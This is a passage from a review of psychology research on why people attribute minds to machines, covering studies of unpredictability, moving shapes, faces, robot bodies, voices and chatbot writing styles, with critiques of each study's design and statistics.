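It is less clear why seeing an intention should help. Waytz suggests that people may be completing a pattern, seeking information that helps them predict, or reasoning from what they know best, themselves. These explanations are compatible but lead to slightly different predictions. In 2008, Whitson and Galinsky made people feel a loss of control, in some cases by giving them random feedback on a task. These people then saw more patterns in the stock market and more objects in images of fuzzy dots, and were more prone to superstition and conspiracy beliefs. If seeing minds is also pattern completion, a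 frustrated user should be about as ready to find a hidden rule in a machine's behaviour as a hidden mind. If people want information, they should be readier to see a mind when knowing a thing's goals would help predict what it does.

Agency includes having goals and plans, so a need to predict should increase attributions of agency more than of feeling. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) develops this idea by linking the need for mastery to agency and the wish for company to experience.

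### Marbles, dogs and losing games

In 2003, Barrett and Johnson had people describe marbles moved by an electromagnet, which only some of the participants controlled. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* recounts that those in control rarely described the marbles as intending anything, while those without control did so significantly more often. But someone who moves a marble herself will naturally say "I pulled it to the left", which leaves little reason to mention the marble's intentions. A useful third group would have watched another person work the magnet on a schedule they knew in advance, so that they could predict the marbles' movements without controlling them.

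Epley, Waytz and Akalis (2008), a separate paper from that year's gadget study, used animals. Participants completed a measure of their general desire for control, then watched a video of two dogs, one of which moved more predictably. They anthropomorphized the less predictable dog more, and people with a strong desire for control anthropomorphized both dogs more. The difference between the dogs fits the theory, but the result for desire for control fits less neatly, because people who badly want control should most need an explanation for the dog that is hard to predict. Their higher ratings of both dogs could also arise if people who desire control happen to be more inclined to see minds in animals generally.

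In Carey Morewedge's 2009 experiments, participants played a series of money games with an unknown partner and had to infer whether it was an intentional agent or a mindless computer. They were more likely to infer an agent when they lost money or received an unfair share. Waytz attributes this to bad outcomes needing more explanation than good ones. But a loss needn't be less predictable than a win, and people may simply look for someone to blame. The players were also deciding whether an agent was there at all, which is different from deciding that a computer has a mind. However, a user who suspects that a person is secretly typing a chatbot's replies is making much the same inference as the players.

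Later work complicates the link between bad outcomes and seeing minds. In *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020) showed people short videos in which one agent tried to do something, such as climb an incline, while another helped or hindered it. When explaining what had happened, participants anthropomorphized more if the behaviour was harmful, but when predicting what would happen next, they did so more if it was helpful. This fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, in which people use the same intention to explain the last act and predict the next one.

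Harris and colleagues also scanned participants' brains in one of their two studies. Harmful behaviour produced more activity in the striatum, a region associated with prediction error, the gap between what a person expects and what happens. That would fit the idea that harm is surprising, but the scans came from only 16 people. Results from cartoon shapes also may not carry over to machines. Harris and colleagues cite research in which people attributed less agency to robots, avatars and corporations that did harm than to harmless ones.

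### Unpredictable robots and gadgets

In 2011, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger led participants to expect a meeting with a predictable robot, a meeting with an unpredictable robot, or no meeting. Those who expected the unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than the other two groups did. They were also more willing to accept it. Someone who doesn't expect to deal with a robot has little need to predict it, so the comparison with the no-meeting group provides evidence about that need as well as about the effect of the robot's behaviour.

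*Making sense by making sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), reports the most extensive set of tests. In the first, a survey, people who said their computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more mind to them. But the malfunctions might not be the cause. Someone who already thinks of her computer as moody may notice and remember more of its failures, and people who spend all day at a computer have more opportunity both to see it fail and to grow attached to it.

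Three further studies compared predictable gadgets and robots with unpredictable ones. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that participants in one version read descriptions of the gadgets. In all three studies, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable machines. Brain imaging also showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about mental states when people evaluated unpredictable machines. This makes it less likely that people were only choosing colourful answers on a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that they believed the gadgets had minds.

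None of these three studies can rule out elicited agent knowledge, since an erratic gadget may just remind people of a person. The payment study comes closest. Researchers randomly assigned participants to receive money for predicting a robot's behaviour or to receive none, then showed them videos of the robot. Those with money at stake anthropomorphized it more. The robot's behaviour did not depend on the payment, so its resemblance to a person can't explain the difference. Money could still have made people watch more closely, and close attention might raise ratings of any trait. Participants also rated the robot on traits that are not specifically human, which is a good way to check for this, but Waytz's later summary reports a result only for the humanlike traits. It also gives the direction of the effects in the 2010 paper without their size. The payment study is the best evidence that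 wanting to predict a machine causes people to see more mind in it, but it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter outside a laboratory.

The 2010 paper also tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the need for control that is supposed to prompt it. Participants watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively, then rated how well they understood and could predict each one. They felt more mastery over the ones they had humanized. Similarly, in research that Waytz cites, people who read about the stock market in human terms became more confident that its trends would continue.

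Neither result shows that people predicted anything more accurately. Waytz himself asks whether a player who humanizes a chess computer is any more likely to beat it. Research on voice assistants has the same limitation. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* treats seeing a mind in an assistant as a way to satisfy the need for mastery, but measures mastery by how competent users judge themselves to be. A false sense of mastery could be worse than none, because people who feel they understand a machine may check it less.

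### Control without prediction

Most of these experiments treat unpredictability and lack of control as one thing, although either can occur without the other. An alarm clock that rolls off the table at seven every morning is predictable, even if its owner can't stop it. With a music player on shuffle, the listener can start, stop and skip songs but can't tell which one is next. Barrett and Johnson's marbles differed in both predictability and control, whereas the gadget studies of 2010 mainly varied predictability.

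The 2024 Registered Report by Xiao and colleagues, which found little or no link between anthropomorphism and chronic loneliness, also found that the less controllable people thought the gadgets were, the more they anthropomorphized them. This link appeared even though many of the ratings were near the bottom of the scale. But the researchers measured perceived controllability without changing it. Someone who thinks an alarm clock has a will of its own is unlikely to describe it as controllable, so the attribution could come first. To rule this out, an experiment would have to give people the same gadget with and without a working off switch.

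Unpredictability does not always make a robot seem more intelligent. *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) compared two ways of controlling a robot that moved around on a table. The reactive version mostly circled and rarely approached the open edge. The adaptive version explored its surroundings and adjusted so quickly that the researchers came to consider it too unpredictable. Participants did not rate the adaptive robot significantly higher in competence or animal-likeness, and they rated the reactive one as more intelligent. This may be partly because participants had to keep the robot from falling off the table, which was easier when it moved steadily.

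*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), a follow-up that aimed to make the two versions look equally competent, found that the adaptive robot did seem warmer. Warmth and competence are not the same as experience and agency, but this is roughly the reverse of what one would expect if unpredictability mainly increased attributions of agency. Depending on the setting, people may see erratic behaviour as a sign of free will or of a poorly made robot.

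### A robot that moves in step

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite effect, that predictability increases anthropomorphism. People who move in synchrony feel more connected and more alike. A robot that copies a person's movements is highly predictable, but it also moves as she does, and this obvious similarity may lead her to credit it with other features of her own, including a mind.

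*The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) tested the two predictions against each other. The experiment used QBo, a small robot with a round, movable head and webcams for eyes. The analysis covers 53 people, who each came for two sessions a week apart. In one session the person and the robot moved their heads in step, and in the other they deliberately did not. The person led for about half the participants, and the robot led for the rest. Afterwards, the participants shared a computer task with the robot, decided how much of a sum of money to give it, and rated its mental states on two questionnaires.

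Synchrony had no significant effect on either questionnaire or on the money. It also had no effect on the size of the joint Simon effect, a reaction-time measure of how far people take a partner into account in a shared task. Dividing the questionnaire totals by the number of items gives these averages, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who led | What the follower did | Five-item scale | Ten-item scale |
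|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Robot copied | 1.61 | 2.63 |
| Person | Robot moved at random | 1.76 | 2.86 |
| Robot, at random | Person copied | 1.74 | 2.80 |
| Robot, at random | Person avoided copying | 1.79 | 2.82 |

The design was a weaker test of unpredictability than it appears, because the robot's own predictability changed only for the 27 people who led. When the robot led, it moved at random in both sessions, and only the participant's instructions changed. The robot that copied participants was the only predictable one in the study, and it received the lowest average on both questionnaires. The three-factor theory predicts this direction, but the differences are small and could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also told the participants who led that the robot would "avoid" copying them, which already describes random movement as if it had a purpose.

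The results also don't establish that synchrony has no effect. The study had enough people to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but questionnaire scores differed between sessions by about half that. With 53 people, a true effect that small would reach significance only about three times in ten. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. These favoured no effect by less than two to one for the questionnaires, which is hardly any evidence, and by nearly four to one for the money. Heijnen and colleagues accept that either synchrony doesn't matter or their design was at fault. Their study does count against a large effect in either direction.

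### What could be unpredictable about a chatbot

*Mirages* (2023), an analysis of anthropomorphism in dialogue systems, draws on effectance motivation to propose that attributing intentions to such a system reduces users' uncertainty and makes them more confident that they can predict it. It does not test this proposal. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites five studies for the effect of this motive on mind attribution, all published between 2010 and 2019, before today's chatbots. Direct tests on chatbots are hard to find, so most of what follows is inferred from studies of gadgets and robots.

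The most obvious possible source of unpredictability in a chatbot is that its answers vary. Chatbots usually select each word partly at random from the likely continuations, so the user with the cover letter could ask for a shorter version three times and get three different letters. But she may never ask twice and so never see the variation. If she does, she won't be able to predict the exact wording, though the general result will be quite predictable, since she gets a polite reply and a shorter letter each time. The theory doesn't specify which kind of unpredictability matters. The gadgets in the 2010 studies might or might not work when used, which is a much more serious problem for their owners than a change of wording.

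A chatbot's refusal is closer to Morewedge's losing games. The user has failed to get what she wanted and may be unable to make the chatbot comply. She might look for an intention behind the refusal and conclude that the chatbot disapproves of her. However, chatbots often refuse in the first person and give reasons, so the wording alone could suggest a mind. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to compare a refusal in that style with an equally unwelcome error message.

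The evidence on errors is mixed. People with unreliable computers attributed more mind to them, but the unpredictable robot on the table scored lower in perceived intelligence. The kind of error may matter. A chatbot might confuse two of the user's former employers, as a person could, or it might repeat the same line forty times, which a person would not do. *Mirages* cites research in which the benefits of anthropomorphism declined sharply when artificial systems failed to mimic realistic human behaviour.

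Users can also explain odd output without mentioning a mind, for example by saying that the chatbot picks its words partly at random. According to the three-factor theory, knowing this should reduce mind attribution. But it only explains why the answers vary and doesn't let users predict the next one. If people see minds mainly because they want to predict behavior, even someone who understands the random selection has a reason to keep treating the chatbot as an agent with goals.

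An experiment could adapt the payment study to a chatbot. All participants would give the chatbot the same tasks, but half would get consistent answers and half would get varied ones. Independent judges would first confirm that the individual answers seemed equally humanlike. Half of each group would earn money for predicting the next answer. If people attribute a mind to an inconsistent chatbot because they need to predict it, payment should increase mind attribution most among those who get varied answers. If inconsistency merely reminds people of humans, varied answers should increase attribution by the same amount with or without payment. Scoring the predictions would also show whether the people who see the most mind in the chatbot are better at predicting its answers.

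## Experiments on movement, faces and voice

In the three-factor theory, elicited agent knowledge depends partly on how the machine moves, looks and sounds, while loneliness and the need for control are states of the person. Researchers test the effect of these features by changing one in a shape, a picture or a robot and checking whether people see more of a mind in it. Sometimes they do, but a feature that makes a thing look human can also have little effect on whether people see a mind in it.

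### The film of moving shapes

The oldest of these experiments used movement alone. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) photographed cardboard shapes one frame at a time to make a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle that has a flap like a door. The large triangle repeatedly strikes the small one while the disc enters the rectangle. Later the large triangle is shut inside, gets out, and follows the other two twice around the rectangle. After they leave, it hits the walls until they break.

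The first group, 34 students (Waytz gives 30), only had to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others mostly saw the shapes as people, though two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. The researchers told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people. This group agreed closely about the characters, with 35 describing the large triangle as aggressive or something similar and 33 saying the disc had gone inside because it was afraid or wanted protection.

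Responses to the film are good evidence that people readily take the intentional stance toward moving shapes, but much weaker evidence that they sincerely believe the shapes have minds. One student in the first group was plainly joking when they wrote of "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt".

Heider and Simmel also tried to work out which movements led to these descriptions. Whenever the door swung, one of the shapes was touching it, and the contact didn't show which was moving the other. Yet everyone saw the shape move the door. The researchers attributed this to other scenes, in which the shapes moved on their own but the door never did. They predicted that if the film had shown the door moving alone, but never the triangle, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle.

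The order of events also affected what viewers saw. In one scene, the large triangle rushes toward the disc, which darts to another corner just before the triangle arrives. Viewers saw the triangle chasing the disc. A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards, so the disc moved first. Only four of them interpreted this scene, but three of those four thought the disc was acting on the triangle. The group's stories of the whole film also varied far more. One student saw an executioner visiting a prisoner, and another saw parents arguing over a child.

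### Which movements matter

The film combines so many movements that it can't show how much each one contributes. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a modern version with 32 new colour videos and 66 viewers, made because researchers had kept reusing the original film. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) cites these videos as evidence that simple shapes can convey many plots besides a fight. But most later work has used displays with hardly any plot.

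Torabian and Grossman review experiments in which a single shape moves across a blank background. The shape tends to look alive if it starts moving, changes speed or turns without anything touching it, but usually doesn't if it keeps a steady course or turns only when something hits it. A short line looks more alive if it turns to point along its new path than if it keeps its old orientation, and circles, which can't visibly point anywhere, look less alive than shapes that can. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* describes a study of adults in which a lone dot seemed more alive the more self-propelled its motion looked.

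A shape can look alive without seeming to have a mind. Viewers usually see a goal only when the shape relates to something else. In one display covered by the 2023 review, arrows move at random but always point at a target, and people see them as hunting it. Infants less than a year old expect a shape to reach its goal by the most efficient route available, such as going around a wall only when there is one. Torabian and Grossman distinguish seeing a goal from attributing beliefs, which explains actions that would otherwise look irrational. A viewer could therefore see a shape as alive and pursuing a goal without supposing that it believes anything.

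*Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, another 2023 review, describes an experiment in which one letter moved as if searching for another among distracting letters. How intentional the movement seemed depended on its direction, its speed and how directly it served the search. How alive the letter seemed may also have depended on how much it interacted with its target.

The review also criticizes the use of ratings, because they can't separate what people see from what they infer. A participant might see only a swerving dot and then reason that something is steering it. Some researchers therefore use tasks with right answers, such as spotting a chase among distractors. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, found that the position of eyes on a moving shape could make people rate it as more alive without making them any better at detecting a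 chase. The eyes may have affected people's judgement of the shape more than their perception of its movement.

### Moving at a human pace

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007), Morewedge, Preston and Wegner proposed that people see the most mind in things that move at about human speed. They first asked 240 people about 22 familiar things, including sloths, hummingbirds and rocks. The more a thing's speed seemed to differ from a human's, the less mind people attributed to it. But these things differ in more than speed, so the researchers next varied the speed itself.

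In one experiment, 63 students watched nine films of robots, animated shapes and action figures, each at a slow, roughly human or fast speed. The students attributed the most consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence at human speed. Speed accounted for about 15% of the variation within a person's ratings, a fairly large effect. However, the slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones three seconds, and changing a film's frame rate can make movement look jerky.

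The best-controlled experiment in the series avoided both problems, but it produced the weakest evidence. It showed 94 students a cartoon in which a purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, and only the speed of the people behind it changed. Students tended to see more mind in the blob when it moved at the same pace as those people. But speed explained only 4% of the variation, and the reported test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

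Morewedge and colleagues also showed students films of pedestrians, and those who walked at an average pace seemed more intelligent and competent. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, suspected that people just liked these walkers more. If a normal pace suggests more mind, these walkers should also seem more scheming, because scheming takes as much thought as planning. Hernandez and colleagues used films from the earlier research and found that people rated average-speed walkers higher on good mental traits and lower on bad ones. General liking for the walkers statistically explained this pattern.

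In their pilot study, ratings of how conscious the walkers were barely changed with speed (5.16 out of 7 for slow, 5.24 for average and 5.22 for fast), which is unsurprising because everyone knows that pedestrians are conscious. The finding still matters for the robot films, because calling a robot intelligent is also a compliment. Calling it conscious or saying it has intentions is less obviously a compliment, so liking may explain only part of the result for robots.

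### Where a face begins to look alive

Morphing software takes two photographs and computes the pictures in between, so a 60% human image lies 60% of the way from a doll to a person. Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, made 20 series of these images, each running from a statue, doll or similar face to a well-matched human one. Sixty students then rated how alive the face looked at 11 points in each series.

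The tipping point, where an image was as likely to look alive as not, was at 64% human. It would have been at 50% if the impression of life had risen in step with the human share of the image. When students scrolled through the series in steps of 2% and picked the first image that looked alive, their choice was 67% human on average. Two months later, 25 of them rated whether the same faces could plan, could feel pain and had a mind. The tipping points for these judgements did not differ significantly from the one for life.

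The change was also abrupt. Another 25 people saw two images in quick succession and said whether they were the same. Looser and Wheatley measured their accuracy with d′, which is zero when someone can't tell the images apart. For images 18 percentage points apart, d′ was 0.78 if the two fell on either side of the tipping point, 0.43 if both faces were nearly human and 0.27 if both were nearly dolls. People therefore noticed a physical difference of the same size best when one face looked like a doll and the other like a person.

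To find out where in the face this information lies, the researchers showed 27 students an eye, a mouth, a nose or a patch of skin on its own. Ratings of the eye alone accounted for 75% of the variance in ratings of the whole face, and the mouth added another 5%. No isolated feature scored above 68% on the scale of how alive it looked, even when it came from an untouched photograph of a person, apparently because people wanted to see the rest of the face.

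The students were in effect deciding whether they were looking at a person or a doll, and anyone who decides that a face belongs to a person will say that it can feel pain. A user talking to a robot already knows that it is a robot, so the result doesn't show that a robot's face must be at least 64% human before people see a mind in it.

The tipping point lay closer to the human end when the doll was less realistic, and it also depends on who is looking. *Group membership shapes mind perception*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans who felt threatened by the other party needed less evidence to see a mind in its members. The researchers suggest that people want to keep track of what a threatening group is thinking, which fits the idea that a need to predict encourages people to see minds.

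### The same behaviour from different bodies

With robots, researchers can keep the behaviour the same and change the body. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 students captioned photographs of eight kitchen scenes, in which a character called Ellis did things such as mopping the floor, breaking a glass or lying about having cooked dinner. Ellis was a woman for about half the students and a humanoid robot for the rest. The students judged the robot's behaviour to be about as intentional as the woman's, though they differed somewhat over which goals and lasting traits could explain it. The similar ratings may reflect the captions more than the pictures, because a still photograph can't show lying, and a caption that uses the word "lies" already implies an intention.

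In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) showed 99 students a video of a robot chatting with someone about its abilities and college football. Some saw Nao, a small humanoid with arms and legs, and others saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras on top and grippers for arms. The script and voice were identical and the movements were similar. The students attributed more human traits to PeopleBot, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Appearance accounted for about 6% of the variation in these attributions.

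Crowell and colleagues suggest that Nao's small size made it seem like a toy, but their measure could also explain the result. Participants ranked 14 traits by how well each fitted the robot. Seven were humanlike, such as thoughtful and jealous, and seven described behaviour, such as agile and muscular. The ranks from 1 to 14 always add up to 105, so one set of traits can rise only if the other falls. If a robot with legs looked more agile, its humanlike traits had to drop in the ranking even if people saw just as much mind in it.

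The two robots differ in many ways besides size. Comparing one robot with another can show that people respond to them differently, but not which feature is responsible. Phillips and de Visser note that researchers have called robots "humanlike" or "humanoid" even when the number and kind of their human features vary widely. They recommend a database that scores robots on 16 features of human appearance, which at least lets researchers choose robots systematically.

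Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) used this database to choose most of their robots for *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, which tested whether a more humanlike robot would make people suspect hidden motives. "Phantom costs" are the catches that people imagine behind an offer that seems too generous. The 664 American participants each saw a picture of one of five robots or a man, and read that the robot or man had offered them a free parking spot. In half the cases, the robot or man also offered to pay them $10 to park there, which most people would find odd.

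The extra money increased suspicion from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The man aroused more suspicion (4.8) than Geminoid, an android built to look like him (4.1). Both aroused more than the four less humanlike robots, which did not differ from one another, so suspicion did not rise steadily with humanlikeness. Each robot appeared in only one picture, so something else about the photographs of the man and Geminoid could have contributed to the difference.

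When participants explained the offer in their own words, they cited beliefs, wishes or intentions far more often for the man than for any robot, but the five robots did not differ from one another. People gave mental explanations more often when a robot added the $10, and mechanical ones, such as its programming, more often when it didn't. When people knew they were dealing with a machine, odd behaviour prompted them to think about its motives more than a human face did. This fits the earlier finding that unpredictable gadgets seem to have more of a mind.

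In the same study's questionnaire, however, people rated the agents that offered $10 as less intentional, perhaps because the items also asked whether the agent seemed rational and intelligent. Higher overall anthropomorphism scores went with less suspicion, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. But that score includes how trustworthy and likeable the agent seems, and creepiness lowers the score. People who find an agent trustworthy will suspect it less, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether seeing a mind leads to trust.

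### When more humanlike means less liked

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they are almost human. He predicted that liking would then drop sharply and recover only once the resemblance was complete. This drop is known as the uncanny valley.

Lebrun and colleagues found that Geminoid had the lowest overall anthropomorphism score of all six agents and compared this to the uncanny valley. The separate ratings fit Mori's idea less well. People found both Geminoid and the man more disturbing and less sociable than the other robots, and the two did not differ on either measure. The man's overall score was higher than Geminoid's largely because people rated him as much more alive. The study shows that people can like a machinelike robot better than a humanlike one, but it doesn't show that liking rises again when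 the agent is human. Participants may have been wary of a strange man who called out to them from the roadside.

Looser and Wheatley also found no uncanny valley. Average pleasantness ratings rose steadily as faces became more human, from 2.1 for pure dolls to a peak of 3.9 for faces that were 90% human, though some participants called certain blends creepy. Greater humanlikeness can evidently reduce liking, but looking nearly human doesn't reliably do so. A drop in liking also wouldn't show that people saw less mind, since Geminoid came second only to the man in how alive it seemed.

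### Watching a robot and using one

In nearly all of these experiments, participants were onlookers. Crowell's students watched someone else talk to the robot, and Lebrun's participants imagined a driver's situation from a paragraph and a photograph. Pictures may be enough for some first impressions. In an earlier experiment that Lebrun and colleagues describe, people did not respond significantly differently to Nao in the room and Nao on a screen, although they accepted an offer more often from a man who was physically present.

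Phillips and de Visser argue that a robot's appearance shapes people's first interpretation of it, and that its behaviour then repeatedly revises that interpretation. With longer use, a humanlike face might raise expectations that the first clumsy answer destroys, or people might stop noticing the face within a week. A three-minute video or a photograph can't show which of these happens. The shapes, dolls and most of the robots also couldn't answer questions the researchers hadn't planned for, whereas a chatbot can discuss almost anything without a face or movement.

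### Hearing the words

Speech is closer to what a chatbot offers. In 2016, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley tested in four experiments whether a voice makes words seem to come from a human mind. Participants read a text or heard someone speak the same words, then judged whether a person or a computer had created them. Without the voice, they were more likely to mistake a human author for a machine. Participants were also more likely to mistake a computer for a human author when they heard a person read a computer-generated script aloud.

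Some participants saw a subtitled video of the speaker without hearing the voice. They were no more likely to infer a human author than people who only read the text. The speaker's face and gestures were fully human yet made no detectable difference, so this comparison separates looking human from seeming to have a mind better than the robot studies do. The result also counts against the simplest explanation of the voice effect, that people assume whoever speaks the words also wrote them. If that were the reason, people who watched the silent video should also have been more likely to infer a human author.

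Speech lost its advantage over text when the researchers removed the natural variation in pace and intonation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder similarly suggests that cues such as tone may convey a human speaker's thoughtfulness. A person who slows down before a difficult word may really be thinking about it. If intonation is what matters, Crowell's use of one voice for both robots may help explain why the humanoid body added so little.

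As in Morewedge's money games, participants in the 2016 experiments were guessing who had written the words, not judging whether a machine has a mind. At the time, a voice with natural intonation was good evidence that a human was involved. It no longer is, because chatbots can now answer aloud in such voices. Most people who talk to a chatbot know that no human is writing the replies. They may still feel that the chatbot itself is thinking, but an experiment on guessing the author can't show whether they do.

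## Experiments that change how a chatbot writes and speaks

Most chatbots have no face or body, so a user who sees a mind in one is judging mainly by its words. Researchers can change those words by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, then ask people what they thought they were talking to. It helps to know first what users notice unprompted, since an experiment could easily vary something few people pay attention to.

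### What users notice

For the first of two studies in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,100 people in ten countries, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and it was instructed not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions.

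Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes, each on a five-point scale. The share who gave it a 4 or 5 was 68% for humanlike, 90% for intelligent, 78% for empathetic and 75% for conscious. They also described in their own words what had made them feel they were or were not talking to a human. Three researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of these answers and added ten from earlier research, such as consciousness and morality. They then used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check everyone's answers for each theme.

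Participants most often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32.1% of them), followed by understanding of the user's perspective (24.4%), response speed (22.5%) and authenticity (18.4%). Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy, and fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, morality, warmth or a soul. These percentages show what people pay attention to but not which way it moves their judgement, since a person who found the replies too fast for a human counts the same as one who found them pleasantly quick.

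Ratings of humanlikeness also varied by country, averaging 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers found this grouping in the data and had not predicted it, and people in some countries may simply use the top of a rating scale more freely. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally further from the United States (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation isn't significant. Ratings rose with age until about 48, according to the published coefficients, and then fell. They did not differ detectably between men and women or between light and heavy users of AI.

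### Why three quarters could call it conscious

Although 75% of people rated the chatbot conscious, almost nobody mentioned consciousness in their own words. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the rating question gave people the idea. That is probably part of the explanation, and it is a known weakness of asking about consciousness directly. The scale also ran only from "unconscious" to "conscious", so someone who meant that the chatbot was responsive and kept track of what she had said would have chosen the conscious end without thinking that it felt anything.

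The two questions also differed in kind. The open question was about what had given participants the feeling of talking to a human, so it called for evidence. Users can't observe consciousness in a chat, though they may infer it from what they do observe. Participants could therefore leave consciousness out of their answers and still think it important.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphize a chatbot because of how it writes and builds rapport, not because of an illusion that it is sentient. But smooth conversation could itself create that illusion. Their second study gives better evidence for separating anthropomorphism from the illusion of sentience, because a more humanlike design raised ratings of humanlikeness but had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness.

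### Which passages seem conscious

In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of a text that make its source seem conscious. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a distinct point of view. Empathy meant recognizing others' feelings, and emotionality meant expressing the AI's own. Then 123 South Korean adults read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage. These participants knew that an AI had written all the passages.

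Kang and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each person:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × logical reasoning + … + b₈ × point of view + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much higher that person rates a passage that scores one point more on self-reflection and the same on the other seven features. Each person gave 99 ratings, which is enough to estimate all nine numbers. The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. Among those 82, self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 and emotionality, such as expressing sadness, for 35. Higher scores on these two features mostly went with higher consciousness ratings. Knowledge was significant for 39, and higher scores on it mostly went with lower ratings. Empathy, such as recognizing someone else's sadness, had no consistent relation to the ratings.

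The regressions show which features correlate with higher ratings, but not that the features caused them, because the researchers did not write two versions of the same passage. A passage with a lot of self-reflection probably came from a conversation about what the AI is, and one full of facts probably answered a factual question, so readers may have been responding to the topic. A more direct test would give some readers the original passage and others the same passage without the sentence that expresses a feeling.

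The features also overlap. Kang and colleagues accepted them as independent enough if the variance inflation factor stayed below 10. At 10, the other seven features account for 90% of the variation in a feature, and its standard error is about three times what it would be if the features were unrelated. A feature could therefore matter to readers and still not reach statistical significance. The scoring of the passages is also a weak point. According to the published method, the three scorers settled disagreements of more than 4 points by consensus, but scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4.

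People may differ in what they look for. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 people into seven groups, including one that responded most to unexpected replies. Fluent language raised ratings in one group and lowered them in another. But the groups averaged only about a dozen people each, and the method always produces groups, so a new sample might divide quite differently.

### Warm, factual and competent versions

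*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an Italian experiment by Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva. They had 163 people chat for eight minutes, on any topic, with one of three versions of a chatbot. The relational version had instructions to be warm, empathetic and humanlike. The factual version kept to the task and avoided emotional language, and the default version had no special style. People who used the relational version thought their chatbot was more capable of feeling emotions than people who used the other versions did. They also felt closer to it and were more satisfied with the conversation.

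Unlike Kang's regressions, this is causal evidence that a chatbot's style affects how much feeling people see in it. It doesn't show which part of the style was responsible, because warmth, empathy and humanlikeness all changed together. The default version scored much like the factual one, so the effect came from adding warmth to an ordinary chatbot rather than removing it. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have since become more relational. If so, today's default might score closer to the warm version.

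A second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the chatbot's questions, which were either small talk or personal questions adapted from an exercise that makes strangers feel close. The personal questions led people to disclose more, and those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive and so felt more connected to it. But the relational style had a larger effect on closeness than the personal questions did.

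In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each used nine versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 and rated each version on seven-point scales. For 58 participants, the versions combined minimal, medium or maximal warmth with the same three levels of competence. For the other 57, the versions varied in cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling).

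The warmest versions of the chatbot scored 1.3 points higher on human-likeness than the least warm, while competence made no detectable difference. Competence had a larger effect on trust, adding 2.3 points compared with 0.6 for warmth. Affective empathy added 0.5 points to human-likeness but had no detectable effect on trust. Cognitive empathy added 0.4 points to human-likeness and 0.5 to trust. The most competent versions also scored 1.0 point higher than the least competent for seeming to grasp the user's state of mind, so people can evidently credit a chatbot with more understanding without finding it more human.

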